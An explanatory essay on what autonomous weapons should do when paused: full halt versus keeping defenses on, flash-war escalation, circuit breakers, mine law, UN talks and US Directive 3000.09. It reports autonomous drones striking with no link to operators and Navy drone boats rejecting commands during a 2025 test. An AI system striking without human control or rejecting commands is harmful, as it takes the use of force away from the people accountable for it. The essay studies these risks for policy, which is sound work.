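# What autonomous weapons should keep doing when they are halted: fail-safe, fail-operational and defense-preserving defaults

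## What a halted weapon goes on doing, and the words for it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Militaries that field such weapons need a way to halt them. A commander may want to hold fire during a truce, a radio link may drop, or a sensor may break. In each case the weapon reverts to its default, which is what its designers built it to do on its own until a new order arrives.

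Choosing that default is hard because "stop" has no single meaning for a force in the field. A pause order to a group of warships applies to moving ships, drones with perhaps an hour of fuel left, and radars tracking objects that may be missiles. A drone that stops flying falls into the sea. If a destroyer stops shooting, it threatens nobody, but its crew can no longer fend off a missile. Designers therefore have to decide for each function whether it stops or continues, long before they can know why a pause will be ordered.

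Some weapons already in use cannot be paused after launch. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station, and onboard software trained to recognize propane tanks most likely picked the exact target, according to officials and drone experts who spoke to Kramer (2026) for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Investigators found no antennas on the Russian drones. If this one also had none, no halt order could have reached it after launch. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed that his aircraft had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him on the mode they flew in: "There is no connection to the drone at all."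 *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the trial used ten drones and killed at least two people. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated it.

Those were cheap one-way weapons with a single job. The choice of default matters more for mixed forces, where the same machines attack, watch and defend.

### Flash wars and circuit breakers

Much of the interest in automatic pauses comes from worry about a flash war, a rapid, unintended escalation in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can step in. Suppose one side's drones turn toward a border to get a better look at something. The other side's software classifies the turn as an attack run and fires, the first side's software fires back, and within a minute or two the exchange has spread to forces that were not involved in the original turn. All of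 this could happen without a decision by either government, even if every program worked as its designers intended.

Nobody has seen this happen. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, is one of the main people warning about it, but even he expects large-scale fighting at machine speed to take several decades to arrive. He told 80,000 Hours in an October 2025 interview that today's capability is limited to automated air and missile defense, which countries have had since at least the 1980s and have seldom used in its automatic modes.

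The term is modeled on the stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon, a fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Prices fell with each round of trading. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close down 348, according to MarketWatch's summary of the regulators' findings, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

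At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME suspended E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund manager's program went on selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause stopped only the trades themselves, and traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, as the Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains. CME Group (2010) credits this feature with letting buyers return, but an exchange is not a neutral judge of its own safeguard, and a single recovery is weak evidence about pauses in general.

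A mechanism that automatically pauses activity when it passes a set threshold is called a circuit breaker. The New York Stock Exchange adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, and regulators added them for individual stocks after 2010. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a circuit breaker for weapons that would hold back offensive action and keep surveillance running.

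They also see the main difficulty, which is that no authority can halt two navies at once the way an exchange can halt all of its traders. Scharre made the same point in a *Foreign Policy* article republished by CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where he works, writing that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. A trader whose orders are frozen for five seconds cannot lose money to a rival who keeps trading, because the rival's orders are frozen too. A navy that halts its weapons has no such guarantee. Its opponent may halt late, only in part, or never, which is why anyone asks whether a halted force should keep its defenses on.

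### What brings a halt about

The simplest cause of a halt is an order to pause from a commander or a government. The machines still work, and the link that carried the order can also carry corrections. Such orders can apply to defensive weapons as well as offensive ones. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that in 2003 the US military effectively took the Army's Patriot air defense system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq after the system had shot down a second friendly aircraft.

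An automatic trigger can halt weapons without a human acting in the moment. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on these weapons, contains a small-scale example. It requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. A battlefield circuit breaker would apply the same logic to a whole force. But an opponent who learns the breaker's threshold can set it off deliberately or stay just below it.

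Faults are different because the broken part may be the one the default relies on. If a radar has begun to show missiles that do not exist, automatic defense is the most dangerous function to leave running. The directive's list of what can cause a failure, as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), includes human error and software coding errors as well as enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

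The list also includes degraded communications, but a lost link is a separate problem because the weapon itself may be working perfectly while no one can tell it to stop or start again. Its software may be unable to tell whether the cause is enemy jamming, bad weather or the destruction of its command post, and each would call for quite different behavior. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive addressed semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and lost contact, it could not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. Under that wording, it could still engage the targets an operator had chosen.

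A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the secretary of defense to update the US directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

In a real fight, the causes of a halt would probably occur together. An attack may well begin with jamming, and a government that hears of the first shots may order a pause that half of its force never receives.

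### Two naval groups and a pause order

In a hypothetical case that helps distinguish the options, two hostile naval groups face each other within missile range. Each has one crewed destroyer, six uncrewed missile boats, and several loitering munitions in the air. Loitering munitions are small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle an area until they find or receive a target. Either side may already have fired when a pause order goes out to both groups.

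The parts of this scenario are plausible. US Navy warships have an automated air defense mode that a crew can switch on when missiles may come in from several directions at once. Uncrewed boats have also sunk warships. Scharre told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Ukraine had basically neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total.

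The pause can touch six functions in each group, and stopping each one has its own price.

1. Moving. The destroyer and the boats can drift or hold their position. A loitering munition cannot. It has to keep circling, fly home or ditch, and circling works only until the fuel runs out.
2. Sensing. A group that switches off its radars cannot see whether the other side has paused. A group that leaves them on keeps collecting the data it would need for a strike.
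3. Communicating. A boat that falls silent cannot receive the order to resume, and its own commander cannot check that it obeyed the order to stop.
4. Protecting itself. A missile boat under attack can shoot down the incoming missile, jam it or turn away.
5. Intercepting for others. The same boat can fire at a missile that is heading for the destroyer, where the people are.
6. Attacking. The boats and munitions can strike the other group.

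A full halt ends all use of force, so self-protection and interception stop along with attack. A partial halt ends attack and leaves other functions running, usually defense and sensing. Neither term covers movement or radio traffic, so a designer has to decide whether those continue.

The Pentagon draws lines very close to the one between self-protection and interception for others. Under the 2023 directive, operator-supervised weapons that select and engage objects rather than people can skip the usual senior review if they defend installations or platforms with people on board against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption includes networked defense, in which the weapon is not located on the thing it protects. A separate paragraph exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 version covered only crewed installations and the onboard defense of crewed platforms. In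 a little over ten years, the exemption thus grew from cases like a ship shielding its own crew to cases much like the six missile boats, which shield the destroyer and one another. These rules determine which weapons need approval, not which functions continue during a pause, though the Department of Defense does require clear procedures for operators to switch system functions on and off.

### Fail-safe and its relatives

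People who write about halted weapons borrow engineers' terms for what a machine does when part of it breaks, but engineers do not agree on what those terms mean. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) list 22 publications on automated vehicles that use such terms without defining them. Most writers who define "fail-safe" apply it to a system that moves to a safe condition when something fails, but at least one pair reserves it for a system "designed not to fail." Some use "fail-operational" to mean full function despite a fault, others a minimal level of service, and others just enough function to reach a safe stop. A navy and its supplier could therefore sign a contract for a "fail-operational" missile boat while one of them expects it to keep fighting after a fault and the other expects it only to get back to port.

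Stolte and colleagues instead offer a taxonomy based on the safe state, which they define as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f*, the system's operability *o(f)* is 1 if it stays in a safe state and still performs its specified function, 0 if it stays safe but no longer performs the function, and −1 in every other case. Finally, they compare the performance still available with the nominal performance of a healthy system.

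| Term | *o(f)* | Function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | continues | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | continues | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | ceases, in a well-defined safe condition | none |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | the system cannot keep a safe state | not relevant |

A car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. The older phrase "graceful degradation" has a similar meaning but emphasizes that the system loses its functions in a planned order instead of all at once. Airliners are fail-operational mostly because they carry spare copies of essential systems.

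On this account, a label describes a machine under a particular combination of faults, and a blanket claim is false if the designers failed to cover even one combination. A missile boat might be fail-operational when one radio fails and fail-unsafe when a radar fault and a software error coincide. The label also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. In the taxonomy's example, two electric motors steer a car, and one breaks and goes slack. The broken motor is fail-safe, but whether the steering as a whole is fail-operational or only fail-degraded depends on how strong the other motor is. By the same reasoning, a missile boat that shuts itself down can be fail-safe even though the group around it has lost a sixth of its boats.

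Many engineers also use the word fail-silent for a component that produces no output after a failure. Stolte and colleagues drop the term, partly because the literature does not separate it cleanly from fail-safe. Their other reason, which is more relevant here, is that a system that normally runs all the time conveys information when it suddenly goes quiet. The officers on the opposing destroyer would notice if six boats' radars shut off at the same time.

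The borrowed terms fit weapons poorly in a few places. An ordered pause is not a fault, so a working weapon that obeys one has not failed. More seriously, "unreasonable risk" leaves open whose risk counts. This rarely matters much for a car on the hard shoulder, since stopping is usually good for the passengers and tolerable for everyone else. But a destroyer that has shut down its weapons is as safe as it could be for the other side and leaves its own crew in great danger. The car industry's main safety standard also counts only harm to people, so by that measure an uncrewed boat that lets a missile sink it has failed safely, a description few admirals would accept. The taxonomy also assumes that the designers have specified the system well and thought through its technical limits, which is a lot to assume when an enemy is looking for the cases they missed.

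The taxonomy does not include "fail-deadly", which comes from nuclear strategy. The term describes a system that strikes back automatically if an enemy attacks it or cuts it off from command, so that nobody can gain by killing the commanders first. By Stolte and colleagues' definitions, such a system would be fail-unsafe, although its builders intend it to behave this way.

### Four answers

There are four possible defaults for the two naval groups. People who favor different defaults disagree partly about values, such as how much danger to a crew is worth accepting to keep the situation calm, and partly about facts, such as whether the other side could tell a defending ship from one preparing to strike.

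- Shut everything down: the destroyer, the boats and the munitions cease all fire, including point defense, the short-range weapons that shoot down missiles and drones on their final approach.
- Stop attacking but keep defending: the munitions and boats suspend their strikes, while radars and interceptors stay on for the whole group (a defense-preserving default).
- Continue with reduced functions: each machine sheds functions in a planned order that depends on what has gone wrong, and may keep some limited ability to attack.
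- Retaliate automatically: the group holds its fire unless an attack or a loss of contact with command sets off a strike that its commanders approved in advance.

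## The case for shutting everything down

Much of the full halt's appeal is that it is the simplest of the four defaults. Its whole specification is that no weapon fires after the halt, even in defense, until a person with authority releases it. A team can test this by feeding the software false radar tracks, jamming its radios and sending it contradictory orders, then counting every launch as a failure.

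A default that leaves defenses running is harder to test than one that shuts everything down, because the team has to decide which launches were correct. Shooting down an incoming missile clearly passes and shooting down an airliner clearly fails, but experienced officers could disagree about a boat that fires on a small reconnaissance drone that might be guiding a missile. Someone would have to settle that disagreement in advance and write the answer into code.

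A full halt also breaks the feedback loop that drives a flash war. A group's software may still mistake a drone's turn for an attack run, but no weapon can fire in response. A full halt works even when nobody knows what went wrong, as is likely in the first minutes afterward. The US military applied the same reasoning on a small scale when it took its Patriot batteries offline in 2003.

Few people explicitly defend a full halt for whole forces. The closest thing to an established tradition is the law of mines, in which governments have since 1907 called for weapons that become harmless on their own.

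### From drifting mines to failure rates

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that drifted into shipping lanes and sank neutral vessels. Governments responded at The Hague in 1907 with Convention VIII. Its first article forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss their target.

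These rules work without an order. Losing control of the weapon triggers the shutdown, so jamming or a commander's death cannot prevent it. But the convention is a limited precedent for a full halt, because it requires automatic shutdown only for mines that have escaped control. An anchored mine that stays on its mooring may remain deadly, and navies often use anchored minefields to protect their own harbors. The belligerents promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time.

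In 1996 governments agreed on limits for how often some land mines may fail to disable themselves. The limits are in the technical annex to Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and they apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that with both mechanisms together no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

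For a field of 10,000 mines, that allows up to 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves after 30 days and up to 10 that still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in at most 1% of cases, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. If one flaw can disable both, the backup must fail less often than that to meet the combined limit.

The same arithmetic is discouraging for a swarm. Suppose a commander halts 100 loitering munitions, and each has a 10% chance of failing to halt. About ten will stay live, and the chance that all 100 halt is roughly 0.003%. At the stricter failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance that all of them halt rises to about 90%. That leaves a nearly 10% chance that at least one can still fire, and a single shot might restart an exchange of fire. The claim that a full halt leaves no machine able to start a fight therefore depends on a failure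 rate well below any that mine law has required.

Mine law's time limits of 30 and 120 days are also too long for a flash war, which could be over in minutes. A mine that has destroyed itself can't be used again, but a government that orders a pause usually wants its weapons intact when the pause ends.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW is also where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, most recently in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated December 18, lists five measures through which states should ensure human judgment and control. One is to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons contain self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms.

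In the mine protocol, a self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, and a self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, by irreversibly exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery.

The "and/or" makes the clause much weaker than a full halt. A weapon could satisfy it with a radio-operated off switch that stops working as soon as the enemy jams the link, or with an internal timer that commanders cannot shorten. A one-way drone without an antenna, like the Russian drones that investigators examined in Ukraine, would arguably qualify if it carried such a timer. The clause also covers only what states should be able to do, not when they should deactivate a weapon or what the weapon should do when nobody is in contact with it.

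The clause on the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon probably survived into the report that the group adopted on September 4, 2026, although the public debate around the adoption does not settle its final wording. The clause was still in the draft on September 1. Speaking for Human Rights Watch in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to keep it. On September 3 the chair went through the changes in a revised draft, according to a transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He announced that he had removed a paragraph, which Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues, but he did not mention removing the deactivation clause.

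More changes followed in the last day and a half. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a meeting the next week, records Austria's delegate regretting the loss of important paragraphs and complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The delegate did not name the paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise describes the final report as falling short of the progress made in the talks, but still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Anyone who wants to rely on the deactivation clause should therefore check the adopted text.

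Those negotiations have not begun. The CCW's Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Keaten, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations. The conference works by consensus, so any country can stop a decision, and Russia blocked the proposal, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). For at least two more years, no treaty on autonomous weapons will require them to have an off switch or to use it.

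### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a stronger text. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked governments to keep the draft's specific measures for human control, though it did not single out deactivation. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, a description close to the mine protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

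That last proposal fits awkwardly with a full halt, because an automatic gun that shoots down missiles fires at the kind of object that the ICRC considers less risky to target. The ICRC worries mainly that a machine will strike a person, or a civilian object mistaken for a military one, and a gun that fires only at missiles poses less of that risk than most autonomous weapons do.

Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, asked governments to open negotiations in 2026 and finish them within a year. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems and for meaningful human control over the use of force. After the Review Conference, the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate."

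Neither organization asked for a full halt. Their emphasis on human control does give some support for a full halt when an uncrewed boat loses its communications link, because nobody can then supervise its defensive fire. It gives much less support for one on a destroyer, where the crew is standing next to the weapon.

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that it understood the text not to rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits a human has authorized beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript of September 4. Türkiye's reading does not bind other governments, but it suggests that a rule requiring weapons to stop defending themselves would meet considerable resistance.

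The chair told the same meeting that the group's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. Delegates had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. Being built for defense therefore does not exempt a weapon from the definition. This suits advocates of a full halt, who would rather not separate offensive weapons from defensive ones.

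The definition also makes a full halt harder to specify, because it covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together." In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next. Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. An engineer told to shut down "the weapon" would need to know whether that includes the destroyer's radar. A workable rule would have to name the launchers and guns that must not fire and exclude the rest of the network.

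### Machines with no safe place to stop

A mine can shut down in place, but a moving machine has to end up somewhere. Designers of uncrewed aircraft face this problem when deciding what an aircraft should do after losing its control link. They have five main options, and each has drawbacks.

| Lost-link default | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a base or preset point | Working navigation, enough fuel | The force loses the machine for the time being, and its route may reveal the base |
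| Loiter | Fuel and clear airspace | An armed aircraft stays overhead, and the choice comes back when fuel runs low |
| Land | Suitable ground nearby | The enemy may capture the machine and study its software |
| Ditch | Open water or empty land | The machine is gone, and a live warhead may remain |
| Self-destruct | A reliable mechanism | The machine is gone, debris falls, and observers may take the blast for an attack |

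Even returning to base, the gentlest option, can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from turning back to base as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. The danger of landing in the wrong place became clear in December 2011, when Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. US officials said they had lost control of it, while Iran said its forces had brought it down.

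Designers also choose how long a machine should wait before treating its radio link as lost. Radio links often drop out for a few seconds, and a munition that ditched at every interruption would be useless. But a long wait leaves an armed machine flying with nobody in charge of it. In 1907, diplomats set a limit of one hour for drifting mines, but many small drones would run out of power before then.

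An enemy can exploit any of these defaults. If a swarm ditches itself after two minutes without contact, an enemy can destroy it just by jamming its link for two minutes. Jamming is a major reason armies want drones that can work without a link, so they are unlikely to accept a default that rewards it. A full halt that begins only when a commander orders it avoids this weakness, but the order cannot reach machines that have lost contact.

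A surface boat is easier to shut down, since it can usually cut its engine and float. But US Navy tests have shown that an idle boat can still be dangerous. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats had rejected commands during a Navy test off California that May. They went idle as a fail-safe and became obstacles for the other vessels in the exercise. Reuters described a separate test off California in the summer of 2025 in which one drone boat stalled and a second ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. That collision was partly the second boat's fault, since a vessel should be able to avoid a drifting obstacle. But a halted fleet will create many such obstacles, and some of the vessels moving among them may also be faulty.

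Self-driving cars have produced better-documented cases. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its procedure for such impacts and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

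The car in this accident had already stopped, and staying put would have been far better. The injury came from a second maneuver, when the car looked for a safer place to stop while it was wrong about its surroundings. People sometimes cite the accident as proof that stopping can be dangerous, but it shows only that moving again after a stop can be. For a halted weapon, this favors the simplest full halt, at least where the machine can stay where it is, because elaborate routines for reaching safety depend on the same sensors that may have caused the trouble.

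The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025 exposed a weakness in driverless cars that rely on remote confirmation. A substation fire contributed to the power cut, which affected roughly 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. The cars still got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

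Stopping to ask a person is a sensible default when one driverless car in a hundred needs help, but it works badly when a single event sends the whole fleet to the same few people. A military pause would be such an event, since every boat and munition would be waiting for the same overworked command staff to release it. However, the cars had no enemy, and a blocked intersection is far less serious than an accidental battle. The road cases are good evidence about how halts go wrong mechanically, but they provide little evidence about whether the benefits of a halt in war outweigh the harms.

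### The two naval groups under a full halt

Suppose that when the pause order reaches both groups, each has already fired two missiles at the other's destroyer from 100 kilometers away. A typical subsonic anti-ship missile covers about 300 meters per second, so the missiles take about five and a half minutes to arrive. If the full halt takes effect at once, neither destroyer may shoot them down, so both crews obey the order and are hit by missiles fired before it.

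Both sides could avoid this by staggering the halt. Attacks would stop immediately, and defensive fire would stop after enough time had passed for every missile already in the air to land. For missiles with a range of 200 kilometers, that would be about 11 minutes later. The rule would still be simple, since it needs only a clock and an agreed maximum range. But for those 11 minutes the halt would be partial, with all the problems of telling defensive shots from offensive ones.

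With no permission to strike, most of the loitering munitions will have to ditch or fly home. Losing them is affordable if they are cheap, and it removes the machines most likely to take dangerous action. The six missile boats can drift, but someone may seize them. Iranian vessels seized unarmed US Navy drone boats twice in 2022 and gave them up after American warships arrived. A drifting boat with missiles aboard would be a more tempting target for seizure, and under a full halt neither the boat nor the destroyer may fire to protect it.

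The destroyer's crew could be killed if its defenses were shut down. A radar mounted 20 meters above the water can see a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 kilometers away, which leaves roughly 90 seconds before impact. In that time the crew would have to notice the missile, decide that the other side had broken the pause, get permission to lift the halt and fire. Crews have failed to defend themselves in time even with no halt in force, as when two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Letting the captain lift the halt alone would save seconds, but the pause would then last only until the more nervous of the two captains lifted it.

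A commander choosing between a full halt and one that leaves defenses on is comparing two dangers. Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks during the pause, and *D* the additional damage an attack does if the group cannot defend itself. Let *q* be the chance that automatic defenses, left running, fire by mistake and restart the fighting, and *W* the damage from the renewed fighting. If *p* is the same under both defaults, the full halt is better when *pD* is smaller than *qW*.

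For six uncrewed boats, *D* is mostly money, so the condition may well hold. With a few hundred sailors aboard the destroyer, *D* is much larger, and a full halt makes sense only if an attack is very unlikely or the automatic defenses are very unreliable. Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *q* for a confrontation like this one. A halt is also likely to raise *p*, because an opponent who knows that the destroyer cannot shoot back has more reason to attack it.

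## The case for stopping attacks and keeping defenses on

An opponent gains from attacking a halted destroyer mainly because the crew is not allowed to shoot down the missiles. A halt that stops only the destroyer's own attacks removes much of that gain, because an opponent who breaks the pause still has to get missiles past working defenses.

Commanders are also more likely to obey a partial halt, which leaves their defenses on. A pause accomplishes nothing if the people in charge of the ships refuse it in advance or ignore it when the order comes. A captain responsible for a few hundred sailors has strong reason to do either if the order includes switching off the guns that protect them. A government that insisted on a full halt might get formal agreement, but crews would be ready to break it at the first unusual radar track.

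Crews cannot fix this by turning their defenses back on when an attack comes, because defenses that don't already have permission to fire will probably fire too late. The earlier example had 90 seconds between detection and impact because it assumed a subsonic missile. A supersonic missile flying at 850 meters per second covers the same 28 kilometers in about 33 seconds, and the last 1.5 kilometers, roughly the reach of a ship's point-defense gun, in under two seconds.

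An interception also differs in kind from a strike, because an interceptor destroys a missile that someone has already launched. If two groups only intercept, neither gives the other anything to shoot at. But this holds only while the machines correctly identify what is coming toward them. A gun that mistakes a patrol aircraft for a missile has carried out an attack, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

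The earlier comparison between the two kinds of halt assumed that an attack was equally likely under both. Without that assumption, let *p₁* be the chance of an attack during a full halt and *p₂* the chance during a partial one. Let *B* be the damage an attack does even against working defenses, and *D* the additional damage if the defenses are off. As before, *q* is the chance that automatic defenses restart the fighting by mistake, and *W* is the damage from that fighting. The full halt then costs *p₁*(*B* + *D*) on average, and the partial halt costs *p₂B* + *qW*. The partial halt is better when

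*p₁D* + (*p₁* − *p₂*)*B* > *qW*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 10% under a full halt and 4% under a partial one. Suppose also that an attack kills 50 people with defenses on and 200 more with them off, and that renewed fighting kills 2,000. The left side comes to 23 expected deaths, so the partial halt is better as long as *q* is below about 1.2%. If defenses deter nobody and the chance of an attack is 4% either way, the limit on *q* falls to 0.4%. Much of the case therefore depends on whether live defenses discourage attacks.

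### Self-defense and the three weapons statuses

American commanders could hardly accept a full halt under the rules they have followed for decades. In the unclassified part of the 2005 US standing rules of engagement, which govern when forces may use force, unit commanders always keep an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A commander may limit how individual sailors defend themselves, but other orders restricting the use of force do not remove the unit's right to defend itself. A full halt would require the US government to rewrite that principle or make an exception to it.

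Yet a workable software default has to be narrower than this legal right, leaving the rest to people. Under the rules, a threat can be imminent without being immediate, so a captain may fire first at a ship that seems about to launch. A unit may also pursue an attacker that remains a threat. People can use that latitude with care, but six missile boats with the same latitude might fire on a ship because a hatch opened. Their "defensive" default would then allow most of what the pause was meant to stop.

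Air defense crews already have something close to a partial halt. Their commander sets one of three weapons control statuses:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

Even the strictest status leaves self-defense in place, so crews would need little new training to understand a pause that works the same way. Navies often call this status "weapons safe" to avoid confusion with "hold fire," an emergency order to stop shooting and, if possible, to keep missiles already in the air from reaching their targets. In air defense, a plain "cease fire" lets those missiles continue. A pause order for autonomous weapons would need to be equally clear about missiles in flight.

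The statuses are a limited model because they depend on a person to decide what counts as self-defense. They also govern only fire at aircraft and missiles, so they provide no rule for a boat's anti-ship missiles. Türkiye's statement at the UN in September 2026 is closer to a rule for machines, since it would keep self-protection functions that work within limits a human set beforehand.

Automated missile defenses are among the least controversial autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the Pentagon's 2023 revision, lists them among the types that dozens of militaries already use with broad acceptance. Under a partial halt, those militaries would continue this existing practice.

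### A breaker written into a treaty

The closest thing to a published proposal for a defense-preserving default is an article by Brown, Gould and Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They doubt that human oversight would stop a flash war. They imagine a system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian land between Belarus and Kaliningrad, and suggests several responses. A commander with only minutes to decide can't check the warning and will probably follow the system's advice. If the system's goal is to win the battle, it may well recommend escalation.

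They would therefore build the pause into the machines. Governments would first agree on an "escalation metric," which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would then require every military AI system, including both autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets to human commanders, to contain a circuit breaker tied to that metric. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance, reconnaissance and target acquisition would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening.

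The breaker limits offensive action, so interceptors can presumably keep firing, but the only explicit provision for defenders is a suggestion that the framework could let them "respond proportionally." The proposal does not specify whether, in the naval example, that would allow only shooting down a missile or also sinking the boat that launched it, which the other side would surely call an attack.

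Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that their breaker could favor an aggressor who reaches its main objectives without tripping it. Any trigger based on how fast a fight grows has this weakness. Suppose the breaker trips when the number of units in a fight doubles within ten minutes. An attacker who adds 5% every ten minutes can double its force in two and a half hours without coming near the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also trip during ordinary patrols and exercises.

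Besides allowing a proportional response, they propose metrics that detect subtler aggression. They accept that defenders may suffer short-term tactical defeats, but argue that the breaker at least ensures a skirmish does not quickly become a wider war. "Ensures" is too strong, because if an aggressor stays below the trigger, the breaker never operates and the defender has to decide alone whether to escalate.

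Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation. Its inspectors can count containers of nerve agent and watch a plant destroy them. A software breaker is much harder to inspect, because a government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. They also want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and test breakers in those simulations. That seems a sensible place to begin, since nobody yet knows what value of the metric separates a minor clash from the start of a war.

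### How the Pentagon treats defense

US policy makes it easier to field autonomous weapons for defense than for attack. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The supervised defensive weapons mentioned earlier are exempt from this review, but they still need testing and legal review and must follow the ordinary acquisition rules. The Department of Defense defines supervision as an operator's ability to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

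The exemption also depends on how commanders use the weapon. They need specific approval to modify it or use it in a way that falls outside the exemption. A navy that fielded a missile boat to defend its destroyer would need that approval before reprogramming the boat to hunt ships.

Scharre (2023), in his line-by-line commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out a drawback of the wider exemption. The old rule kept people next to the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, but the new one drops that condition. He also notes that a weapon protecting a crew can skip review only if it is for intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks that are very fast or very numerous. A weapon protecting an uncrewed vehicle has no such limit. One would expect the opposite, since losing an uncrewed boat mostly costs money, while a mistaken shot in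 its defense can kill people.

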